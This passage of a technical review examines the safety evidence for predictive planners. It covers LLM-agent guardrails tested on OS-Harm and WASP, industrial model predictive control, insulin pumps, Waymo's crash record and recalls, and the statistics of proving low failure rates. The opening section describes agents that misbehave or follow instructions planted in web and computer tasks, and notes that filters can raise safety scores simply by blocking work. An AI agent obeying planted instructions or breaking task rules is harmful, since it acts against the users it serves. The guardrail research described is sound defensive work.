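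They tested it with an agent based on GPT-4o. OS-Harm consists of computer tasks in which the agent may misbehave or encounter planted instructions, and WASP consists of web tasks with planted instructions. HarmonyGuard is an earlier filter that judges an action only by the current situation.

| | No filter | HarmonyGuard | SafePred |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm: followed the rules | 87% | 93% | 99% |
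| OS-Harm: completed the task | 22% | 24% | 35% |
| WASP: followed the rules | 54.8% | 92.9% | 97.6% |
| WASP: completed the task | 63.1% | 76.2% | 97.6% |

SafePred improved both safety and task completion, which is unusual for a filter. On OS-Harm, it used 86% more tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) than the agent alone. It also took about three times as long, as did HarmonyGuard.

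HarmonyGuard achieved nearly nine tenths of the safety gain on WASP without prediction. The evidence on delayed harm is even more limited. Chen and colleagues classified 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as having long-term risk. Judging by the percentages, the agent broke the rules in three of these tasks without protection and in none with SafePred. With a general safety prompt, the agent also broke no rules, but it completed only one of the 44 tasks.

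Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the approach more broadly and with newer models in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. Their agents worked without predictions, with predictions they could request, or with a gate that blocked actions predicted to be unsafe. The table compares agents without predictions to agents with the gate. The first two columns are scores out of 100 on office-type digital tasks. The third is the percentage of simulated household tasks that the agent completed with confirmed safety.

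| Agent's model | Staying within limits | Task completion | Safe household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

On the digital tasks, the gate made all four agents safer, although none came near the 99% that SafePred reports using a different measure on different tasks. On the household tasks, the gate helped only one agent. It also multiplied token use by 6.3 on the digital tasks and by about three on the household tasks.

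Predictions improved safety less when the agent could ignore them. Two of the four agents became less safe on the digital tasks when they could request predictions. They requested at least one in only 25% to 47% of runs. They usually changed their action after seeing a prediction, but at most a fifth of the cases counted as a safety improvement.

Zhao and colleagues then checked the predictions against recorded runs. Several models missed many more of the risky actions when they had to predict beyond the next action, but their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable. Accuracy can stay high despite such failures because most actions are safe. If 5% of actions are risky, a model that never gives a warning is 95% accurate.

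They also used the Qwen agent to test whether the content of the predictions mattered. Replacing the real feedback with irrelevant content raised the agent's safety score by a further 3.5 points but lowered its task completion by 10.5. With fully inverted predictions, task completion fell to 13.7 and the safety score reached 90.1, because an agent that gets almost nothing done breaks few rules, like the simulated robot that never moves.

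In a last variant, the researchers ran each proposed action in an isolated copy of the system and used the real outcome in place of the prediction. The agent scored 84.7 for safety and 78.3 for task completion, no better than with the language model's predictions. More accurate one-step predictions would therefore have helped this agent little. Some actions cause harm only in combination with later ones, and checking one action at a time can miss them even when the exact result of each action is known.

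Developers of such filters can repeat the test with irrelevant or inverted predictions. If the safety score stays high, the improvement comes from blocking or delaying the agent, and a simpler restriction, such as barring it from sending files outside the company, might work as well.

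## Predictive planners already in safety-critical service

Predictive controllers already run refineries and chemical plants, and they dose insulin. Robotaxis also predict what will happen before they choose a path. The models in these systems range from tables of plant measurements to large neural networks.

| | Refinery or chemical plant | Insulin pump | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it predicts | Temperatures, pressures, flows, product quality | Blood glucose | Movements of the car and of other road users |
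| Model | Usually linear, fitted to tests on the plant | A few equations, adjusted to the wearer | Large neural networks |
| Horizon | Minutes to hours | Half an hour to a few hours | Several seconds |
| What can overrule it | Operators, a separate shutdown system | The wearer, dose limits in the pump | On-board checks, the operating company |

### Refineries and chemical plants

Engineers build the model for a plant controller by opening a valve slightly and recording how temperatures and flows respond. The model predicts the effect of an action and comes from data, so it counts as a very small learned world model. Engineers at Shell and at the French company Adersa developed the first such controllers in the 1970s. Joe Qin and Thomas Badgwell counted more than 4,500 applications in a survey of vendors published in 2003.

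Suppose a test on a distillation column shows that opening a steam valve by 1% raises the temperature by 0.3 °C after 10 minutes and by 0.8 °C once it settles. Ten minutes ago, the controller opened the valve by 2%. This will raise the temperature by 1.6 °C in total, of which 0.6 °C has happened and 1.0 °C is still to come. The column is now at 148 °C, so it will settle at 149 °C if the valve doesn't move again. Its limit is 149.5 °C. The controller rejects opening the valve by another 1%, which would bring the column to 149.8 °C, but can open it by 0.5%, which would bring it to 149.4 °C.

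The controller also uses measurements to correct its predictions. If the model predicted 148 °C for this moment and the thermometer reads 148.4 °C, the controller adds 0.4 °C to all its predictions, and even the smaller move is now too large. This handles slow, steady model errors well because a column takes half an hour to respond and the controller typically recalculates every minute or so.

Companies buy MPC mainly because it makes money. If a temperature fluctuates with a standard deviation of 2 °C, a cautious operator keeps the average 6 °C below the limit. A controller that halves the fluctuation lets the operator run 3 °C closer to the limit, where the plant often produces more.

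MPC usually sends target values to basic controllers, each of which keeps one temperature, flow or pressure steady, rather than moving the valves directly. If MPC fails or an operator switches it off, the basic controllers keep working. A safety instrumented system, with its own sensors, logic and valves, shuts the process down when a reading passes a fixed limit. If MPC pushed a vessel past its pressure limit once a year and the shutdown system failed one time in 1,000, independently of MPC, both would fail together about once in 1,000 years. As in the Simplex architecture, engineers therefore don't have to verify the planner itself.

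The separate protection has to work, though. At BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, operators overfilled a tower during a start-up while a faulty instrument showed the level falling. A separate high-level alarm didn't sound, and the resulting explosion killed 15 people. The accident wasn't a failure of predictive control, which plants normally switch on only once they are running steadily. For the same reason, the long record of industrial MPC applies mostly to normal operation. That record documents use but doesn't measure safety, since there appears to be no public count of how often these controllers propose dangerous actions.

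### Data-centre cooling and learned plant controllers

In 2018, DeepMind and Google put a neural-network controller in charge of cooling in several Google data centres. Every five minutes, it read thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and chose the best combination that met the safety constraints. DeepMind reported average energy savings of about 30%. An earlier version, from 2016, only made recommendations to the operators and used separate networks to predict temperature and pressure an hour ahead.

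The controller discarded actions for which its networks' predictions were too uncertain and checked the rest against limits set by the operators. The local control system then checked them again before carrying them out. Operators could turn off AI control at any time, and the system would revert to its existing rules. Google also kept the controller within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, which reduced the savings. This arrangement resembles a refinery's, with a large neural network in place of the linear model. It is probably the best early example of a learned planner in industrial service, although a cooling failure mostly threatens computers.

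Learned controllers have since reached chemical plants. In 2022, a system from the automation company Yokogawa controlled a distillation column at an ENEOS Materials plant for 35 days, and the plant adopted it for regular use the following year. In 2025, Yokogawa announced that several of its AI agents were controlling part of Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers were trained by reinforcement learning and, as far as Yokogawa's descriptions show, are reactive policies. They are evidence that a plant can run on learned control with its usual protections in place, but not that planning makes the plant safer. The reports of their benefits also come from the companies involved.

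### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too much insulin can make them unconscious within hours, and too little can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. An automated system reads a glucose sensor under the skin, usually every five minutes, and adjusts the dose from a pump. Prediction is useful because injected insulin keeps working for several hours and the pump can't remove it.

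Suppose the sensor reads 180 mg/dL, the target is 120, and one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50. A rule that uses only this reading would give 1.2 units. But 0.8 units from earlier doses have yet to act and will lower glucose to 140, so a predictive controller gives 0.4 units. The simple rule would lower glucose to 80, close to the low-glucose threshold of 70.

If the sensor reads 180 mg/dL when the true glucose is 120, the predictive controller's extra 0.4 units of insulin are dangerous. The earlier doses will already lower glucose to 80, and the extra insulin will lower it to 60. The pump can stop giving insulin once the readings fall, but if the sensor keeps reading 60 mg/dL too high, they won't fall far enough to trigger this.

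Several commercial insulin-delivery systems use model predictive control (MPC), including Insulet's Omnipod 5, which predicts glucose 60 minutes ahead, and CamAPS FX, developed at the University of Cambridge. Tandem's Control-IQ predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead and uses a set of rules to adjust the insulin dose. Trials measure time in range, the share of the day with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

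| System | Trial | Change in time in range | Severe low glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omnipod 5 | 240 people, 3 months, no control group | Children 53% → 68%, teenagers and adults 65% → 74% | 3 events |
| CamAPS FX | 74 children aged 1 to 7, each using both treatments for 16 weeks | 8.7 points higher than with an ordinary pump and sensor | 1 event |
| Control-IQ | 168 people, 6 months, randomised | 11 points higher than with an ordinary pump and sensor | None |

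Eleven percentage points is more than two and a half hours a day, a large benefit for the wearer. The evidence on severe lows is much more limited, because the Control-IQ trial had only 112 people use the system for six months, or 56 person-years. Even with no severe lows in that time, the true rate could be as high as five per 100 person-years.

Methods other than prediction also work. Medtronic's MiniMed 780G builds on a classical feedback controller, which reacts to the current reading, its trend and the insulin still active. Time in range rose from 69% to 75% in its main US trial, which had no control group. The trials differ too much to rank the systems, but they do not support LeCun's claim that prediction is the only way to build a reliable agent.

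The protections are less independent than in a refinery. The pump limits its doses, and Omnipod 5 falls back to a cautious fixed rate if it receives no sensor values for about 20 minutes. But the low-glucose alarm usually relies on the same sensor as the controller, so a reading that is too high affects both. The wearer can check the reading with a finger-prick test if they have reason to doubt it. Most systems also require the wearer to announce meals, and if the wearer announces a meal but doesn't eat it, the result is an overdose that the controller can only partly correct.

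Most recalls have involved parts around the predictive controller. In November 2025, Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors gave falsely low readings, and said it had received reports of 736 serious injuries and seven deaths worldwide that might be connected. Many people use these sensors without an automated pump, but a pump acting on such readings would withhold insulin the wearer needed. In 2023, Insulet corrected a phone app that could ignore a leading decimal point, so that .5 units became 5. A glucose model can't prevent this error, but a limit on dose size might.

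### World models and planners in cars

The driving industry uses the term "world model" mostly for simulators. Waymo's world model generates camera and lidar data for training and testing the driving software, including scenes such as a tornado or an animal on the road. It doesn't steer the car. Comma.ai trained the driving policy of its driver-assistance system inside a learned simulator, but a human has to supervise the system on the road.

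Some research systems run a world model while driving. Zidan and colleagues describe LCDrive, which alternates between proposing actions and predicting their results in latent space, and FutureX, which runs its world model only in complicated scenes. Both are planners in the sense used here, but neither has a public safety record like Waymo's.

Waymo says its cars also use neural networks to forecast how other road users will move and to propose paths, and a separate on-board layer to check those paths. The company has not disclosed how much the final choice of path depends on comparing predicted outcomes, so its record can't be credited to planning alone.

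The forecasts affect safety. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, and the software wrongly predicted the pickup's path. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) lists the resulting recall among several in two years. Because every car in a fleet has the same model, several cars can make the same unusual mistake within minutes, which would be unlikely with human drivers.

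### Waymo's crash record

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

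The first row represents about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. The benefit varies by crash type. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404, and 88 front-to-rear crashes, compared with an expected 169.

Waymo's crash data come from reports it must file with the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The human benchmark comes from police reports and mileage data for passenger vehicles on surface streets, weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives most. NHTSA estimates that police reports miss 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury figure to account for them. Without this correction, the difference for injuries would be 74% instead of 82%.

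Adjusting for empty cars would make a similar difference. A car with nobody in it has fewer people to injure, and Jang (2026) reports in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that about half of driverless crashes involve an empty car. Among driverless crashes severe enough for the comparison, someone was hurt in 44% of those with passengers in the automated car and in 14% of those without. If all Waymo's crashes had caused injuries as often as those with passengers, its advantage for injuries would be about 72%, or 59% if the correction for unreported human crashes were also removed. These estimates are rough because Jang's sample covers several companies and earlier years. But Waymo would still have an advantage, and there is also an 82% difference in the airbag figures, which depend much less on who is in the car.

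Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in *Rise of the machines*. They read the crash reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. They were also rear-ended 40% less often, which is evidence against the suspicion that they avoid crashes by braking so abruptly that other drivers hit them.

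IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the difference by city ranged from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, with 35% fewer in San Francisco. The Austin figure means little because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, enough for a couple of crashes at the average human rate. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is 90% fewer, but it counts only crashes with injuries and covers more recent miles. For injury crashes in all the cities combined, the two comparisons found 81% and 82% fewer.

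IIHS is independent of Waymo, but Waymo supplied the mileage and the crash descriptions. Jang, who used a language model to classify the same kind of reports, found that the descriptions often leave out facts recorded elsewhere on the form. In 46% of the crashes where the form named a police agency, the model classified the crash as not reportable and the description didn't mention the police. Even if IIHS had missed a third of the reportable crashes because of such omissions, Waymo's rate would still be about 52% below the human rate.

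The human drivers Waymo is compared with include drunk drivers and people in old cars. An insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), found 92% fewer injury claims than for drivers in general and 90% fewer than for drivers of the newest cars. Waymo says a comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be difficult because nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover.

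Together, these findings are good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the city streets where they operate. They don't apply to driverless cars in general. Waymo is the only US company that publishes the mileage needed for this comparison. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the open-source driving system Autoware in simulation and on a track. Autoware showed only 6 of 14 required skills and crashed about 1,000 times as often per mile as an average human driver.

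The crash record doesn't cover all conditions either. The cities where Waymo operates get little snow, and its human benchmark excludes freeways. The IIHS study also excluded freeways because, according to Collision Repair Mag, Waymo did not yet operate on them during the study period.

### Recalls and the freeway ban

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that Waymo's engineering director, Pierre Kreitmann, pointed out at the time that construction and police activity can be different on freeways. Construction and police activity were the situations that caused trouble.

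In April and May 2026, Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones 13 times, seven of them on a single day in the San Francisco Bay Area. The cars drove past closure signs or between cones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have failed to recognise the zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. A software update improved recognition, changed the priorities and made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one of these zones. All 3,871 affected vehicles had the update by 29 June.

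In November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on a freeway. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports. Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips in other states too. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the construction-zone incidents, so counting crashes would not have revealed the problem.

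A recall over school buses has a similar history. In 2025, Waymo cars stopped or slowed for buses with flashing red lights, then drove on before the lights went off. Waymo designed its software not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. According to the company's explanation, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the car moved on because its software determined that it might be in the way. Waymo updated the software in November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the violations had happened after it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

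NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that on faster roads, a Waymo car that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane might slow down but not stop. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into such a lane on a road with a 40 mph limit.

In the school-bus and flood cases, the car had the relevant information but gave it the wrong weight, so better recognition alone would not have been enough. The same may be true of some of the construction-zone entries. These cases show the difficulty of choosing between penalties and hard limits in a commercial product. "Never pass a school bus with its stop arm out" can be a hard limit, but "never enter a closed lane" needs exceptions, such as when a police officer directs traffic through it. Developers have to rank these rules in advance, and the failures show how hard it is to anticipate every combination.

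Another recall concerned hidden state, in this case a traffic officer's instruction that still applied when the car could no longer see the officer. A Waymo car stopped at the officer's signal. When something then blocked its view of the officer, the car moved off and collided with another vehicle, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* and AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*.

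The most serious open case is also the closest to the example of the child behind a parked van. In January 2026, a child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. By Waymo's account in Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch*, the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child, who suffered minor injuries. Braking removed about 88% of the impact energy, but federal investigators could still ask whether 17 mph was slow enough next to an SUV that might hide a child.

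Stopping is not always a safe fallback for a robotaxi, because a stationary car can block an ambulance. CBS News reports that Waymo's cars shut down in the streets during a power outage in San Francisco. In several of these cases, the stronger protection came from people at Waymo or a regulator, who kept the fleet off freeways or flooded roads, but only after the first incidents.

### How far the successes carry over

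The successful plant controllers and insulin pumps use models that people can check. An insulin model has a few variables. The largest refinery controller in Qin and Badgwell's survey had about 600 measured outputs, but each was a quantity, such as a temperature or a flow, that a technician can verify with an instrument. V-JEPA 2-AC predicts about 360,000 numbers per frame, which have no names or units.

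These planners work partly because they have time to correct errors, not only because the physics is known. An insulin pump's model is often wrong because the wearer's response to insulin changes with exercise, illness and time of day. The pump still works because glucose changes slowly, each automatic dose is small, and a new reading arrives within minutes. Refineries and data centres also leave time for correction, but a car travelling at 10 m/s may have only one second, and a robot arm near a person may have less.

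Operating range also matters. The refinery controller runs in steady operation, Google limited its cooling controller to a narrower range than the equipment required, and Waymo's best evidence comes from surface streets in a few cities. When Waymo expanded to freeways, new failures appeared within months. A general-purpose world model is attractive because it is meant to work in many places, but its developers would have to either limit where it is used or test it separately in each place.

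Waymo's record is the best reason for optimism about larger models, because it shows that a system with large neural networks can injure far fewer people than human drivers do, including fewer pedestrians, whose behaviour no equation describes. But Waymo achieved this with cameras, lidar, radar, detailed maps, on-board checks and years of supervised driving, so its record is weak evidence of how safe a planner would be if it relied mainly on a world model learned from video.

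A planner with a learned world model could be introduced in factories the way model predictive control (MPC) was introduced in refineries. It would choose target values within fixed limits, basic controllers would carry them out, and a separate system with its own sensors would cut the power if a machine left its permitted range. With this design, a wrong prediction usually interrupts production rather than injuring someone. The design works where a few simple sensors can detect danger and stopping is safe, but neither is true for a robot that hands tools to a surgeon.

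## How much evidence safety-critical use requires

A factory that runs a planner within fixed limits, with a separate system that can cut the power, still has to show that the combination is safe enough. Safety engineers define "safe enough" as a maximum rate of dangerous failures, and the rates they require are too low for ordinary testing to confirm.

### Failure-rate targets

IEC 61508 is the international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as shutting down an overheating reactor. It sorts these functions into four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4. For a function that works continuously, like the steering of a driverless vehicle, the level limits the number of dangerous failures per hour. For a function that acts only in an emergency, it limits the share of emergencies in which the function fails. At SIL 4, a continuous function may fail dangerously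 between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-8}$ times per hour, or at most once in 100 million hours, according to Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels: an overview of system design risk analysis*. The UK's workplace safety regulator, HSE, does not accept claims of a rate below $10^{-9}$.

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, sets a target of less than $10^{-8}$ per hour for random hardware failures in its strictest class. Under European and US guidance for large aircraft, any failure condition likely to destroy the aircraft should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours.

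*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) reports that human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. At 25 mph, that is about $2.7 \times 10^{-7}$ deaths per hour, 27 times the ISO 26262 target. The target is stricter partly because a vehicle has many functions whose failure can kill someone, and their failure rates add up.

None of these standards simply applies its number to software. The ISO 26262 target covers hardware faults, and aviation regulators judge software mainly by how its developers specified, wrote and tested it. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, describe an apparent oddity in IEC 61508, which gives a safety function a reliability target but doesn't require anyone to demonstrate that the software meets its share of that target. The standard recommends development methods instead.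 Relying on those methods is much less useful for a learned planner, because reviewers can't read 300 million parameters the way they read a program, so more of the evidence has to come from tests.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails dangerously with probability $p$ in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. If that probability is below 5%, a clean test would have been unlikely, so testers can rule out this value of $p$ with 95% confidence. The largest value they can't rule out satisfies

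$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

This is the rule of three. Even if all 480 hardware runs in Cao and Bansal's test of safety filters had ended without a failure, they would only show that the failure rate is below about 0.6% per run. The claim from the braking example, at most one collision in ten million stops, needs 30 million stops without a collision. A hundred vehicles making 500 stops a day each would take 20 months to complete them. A single collision would raise the factor from 3 to 4.7 and lengthen the test to more than two and a half years.

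The same rule holds for hours of operation if failures occur at a constant rate. Ladkin and Littlewood list the failure-free records that the IEC 61508 levels would need at 95% confidence:

| Level | Limit per hour | Failure-free hours | One machine, running non-stop | Limit per demand | Failure-free demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 | 34 years | 1 in 10 | 30 |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-6}$ | 3 million | 340 years | 1 in 100 | 300 |
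| SIL 3 | $10^{-7}$ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | $10^{-8}$ | 300 million | 34,000 years | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

For 99% confidence, every record must be about half as long again.

### Why longer testing doesn't solve the problem

Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more often than human drivers. This would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require recording about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are more common, so a few million miles are enough to compare injury rates with those of human drivers.

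Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles by June 2026, but they did so with passengers on public roads, and their software changed along the way. This is consistent with Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that developers can't prove such cars safe by test-driving them before release.

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, examined two ways of reaching a low failure rate with less testing in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Their target was one failure in a billion ten-hour flights.

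One way to estimate a program's reliability is to fix each fault that testing reveals and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target failure rate after 23 fixes, but the last fault would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

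Another way to make software more reliable is to have three teams write the same program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. However, in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than independence predicts, apparently because some inputs are hard for everyone.

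Testing can't establish independence at these failure rates either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure, so the versions would look independent. Independence would imply a joint failure rate of $3 \times 10^{-10}$ per hour, less than 1/300 of the true rate. There is even less reason to assume that the members of an ensemble of world models fail independently, since they usually share their architecture and training data.

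### When a clean record counts

Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who wants to use an existing operating system for a SIL 3 function and has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours. That is three times the required record, but they reject the inference that the system is therefore reliable enough. The inference is valid only if future inputs have the same distribution as past ones, testers detected every failure, and no hidden factor affects the result.

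Here, "the same distribution" means an identical one. Some critical software enters a maintenance mode when it receives a rare combination of inputs. The operating record won't contain that combination if nobody used it in normal service. If it occurs in a new application, the software stops performing its function, even though the new inputs otherwise match the old ones.

Their example of a hidden factor is a program's dependence on GPS signals, which its developers had tried to avoid. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working as intended. Developers know even less about what a learned encoder depends on. For instance, researchers discovered LeWM's dependence on the background colour only by changing the colour.

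Camera images make the condition on inputs even harder to meet, because the same sequence never occurs twice. Testers have to argue that new scenes resemble the old ones in every way that matters, and they can't base that argument on the failure record. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

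### What simulation, prior evidence and staged release add

According to GlobalSpec, Kalra and Paddock suggest supplementing road tests with accelerated testing, simulators, mathematical models, scenario tests and pilot studies. Simulators can supply the test hours, since ten thousand simulations, each running 100 times faster than real time, would cover 300 million hours in under two weeks.

Simulated hours are evidence only about the conditions the simulator produces. Suppose the simulator omits a kind of reflection that occurs once in a million hours and causes a dangerous failure in one case out of ten. That reflection alone would add $10^{-7}$ dangerous failures per hour, ten times the SIL 4 limit, and no number of hours in that simulator would reveal it. Simulation is therefore better for finding faults than for proving a failure rate. It can present the planner with a child behind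 a parked van 10,000 times, which no road test could do.

Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for slow systems. By their formula, a controller that acts once a minute would need about 1,900 years of testing if each input took a tenth of a second. Ten thousand computers could now do that in ten weeks. This makes such testing more practical for refineries than for robots, provided that the simulated plant behaves like the real one.

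Assessors usually know something about a system before they test it, and this prior evidence can shorten the test. Suppose the design and earlier tests lead them to believe there is a 90% chance that the system is good and fails on average once in $10^8$ hours, and a 10% chance that it is bad and fails once in $10^5$ hours. After 460,000 hours without a failure, the probability that the system is bad falls to 0.1%. But if a bad system would fail once in $10^7$ hours, the same record lowers the probability only from 10% to 9.6%. The conclusion then depends almost entirely on the assessors' initial belief, so they have to justify that belief separately.

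In a staged release, developers start with a few machines, low speeds or human supervisors, and expand as evidence accumulates. Early success by itself is weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be one in 10,000 hours after 30,000 failure-free hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, could average one dangerous failure a day. Early stages therefore need protection that limits the harm from a failure, such as a speed low enough that a collision is unlikely to injure anyone.

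### Dividing the target between two systems

A factory can reduce the burden of proof by giving the planner only part of the target. IEC 61508 lets a company treat the machine's normal control system as unverified, but then allows it no claim better than $10^{-5}$ dangerous failures per hour. If a separate protective system fails in at most one emergency out of 1,000, and its failures are independent of the planner's, the combined rate is

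$$10^{-5} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-8} \text{ per hour.}$$

Both figures are practical to test. The planner needs 300,000 failure-free hours, which 100 robots can complete in about four months. The protective system needs 3,000 successful responses. Together, these tests take a thousandth of the hours needed to test the combined rate directly.

This reduction in required evidence depends on the two systems failing independently. Both might fail to detect a person crouching in dark clothing, for example. If such shared causes account for 1% of the planner's dangerous failures, the combined rate is at least $10^{-7}$, ten times the target. Testers should therefore try the protective system in situations that mislead the planner as well as typical ones. To prevent shared failures, HSE recommends using different technologies and physically separating the systems. It also prefers simple technical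 solutions to complex ones.

A simple backup also makes the probability of failure easier to calculate. In 2012, Bev Littlewood and John Rushby analysed a complex system backed up by one so simple that it might contain no fault at all. If an assessor knows the probability that the complex system fails and the probability that the simple one contains any fault, they can multiply the two without showing that the systems fail independently. In practice, assessors have to estimate both probabilities, and their doubts about them may be related. The result still favours a short, formally verified filter over a second neural network.

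### Whether a planner is easier to assure than a reactive policy

Testers can examine a planner part by part. They can measure braking distances on a track and compare them with the world model's predictions, or run the search on a problem with a known best answer. With a reactive policy, they can't tell from a wrong action whether the network got the distance, the brakes or the goal wrong.

A planner also produces evidence when nothing goes wrong. If it makes a one-step prediction every tenth of a second, its software can check 36,000 predictions per hour, each against the next observation. Worn brakes would show up in those checks during ordinary stops, possibly long before an emergency.

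These advantages help more in finding faults than in proving a failure rate. Low prediction error didn't guarantee working plans on the Push-T task, and components that pass their own tests can still form a fragile control loop. The planner may also select unusual plans that a test on recorded driving didn't cover.

The planner's flexibility makes this worse. A new objective makes the planner select different plans, which changes the inputs to the world model, so the old record no longer has the input distribution that Ladkin and Littlewood require. An operator who can choose among ten goals and five safety margins has 50 configurations. Testers can combine records from different configurations only if they can show that the differences don't matter. Even a more cautious setting needs its own test, because it can increase violations, as Younger's widest margin did.

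Retraining a planner or a reactive policy invalidates its test record, but a reactive policy with a single task has fewer settings and a more predictable computing time than a planner. A company may therefore find the policy easier to approve for a machine that will do one job for ten years. If the machine's tasks change often, the company would have to retrain and retest a policy each time, while a planner with a fixed list of approved goals and margins could need less new evidence.

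### Four levels of evidence

Wang and colleagues sort evidence about world models by how close it comes to real operation. They distinguish four levels, which would look like this for the braking vehicle:

| Level | What testers examine | For the braking vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Predictions and their stated uncertainty | Error in the predicted stopping distance |
| Planning | Which plans the model accepts and prefers | Share of accepted plans that would really break the 2 m limit |
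| Behaviour | What happens when the system acts | Collisions and near misses per 1,000 stops |
| Operation | Monitoring, recovery and updates in service | Time taken to notice worn brakes, and whether an update brings back an old fault |

Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. Many of the studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed show a failure in the model or the planner, but fewer trace its effects on actions, feedback and later updates. Most studies at the operational level test a single detector, switch to a backup controller or release. None of the evaluation methods they examined covers the whole sequence from the internal state to physical harm, timely intervention and the withdrawal of a faulty update.

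Much of the research on planners has the same limits. The probes of LeWM's latent state provide evidence about a model, and the adversarial rates that Tian and colleagues measured provide evidence about planning. Younger's violation rates and the robot tests of latent safety filters provide evidence about behaviour, but only in simulation or on a laboratory bench. Domberg and Schildbach's miniature car provides operational evidence about detecting and adapting to a change, but over minutes rather than years.

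Wang and colleagues also note whether a study isolates the world model's contribution. Waymo's record doesn't isolate it, because it measures the whole system. Even a laboratory study that isolates the model perfectly may provide no evidence of long-term safety.

To connect the first two levels, they propose evaluating the same set of plans in the world model and in an independent reference, such as a detailed simulator. If $\hat\tau$ is the plan the world model selects, $\tau^*$ the best admissible plan according to the reference, and $U_{\text{ref}}$ the reference's score, the loss from using the learned model is

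$$U_{\text{ref}}(\tau^*) - U_{\text{ref}}(\hat\tau) .$$

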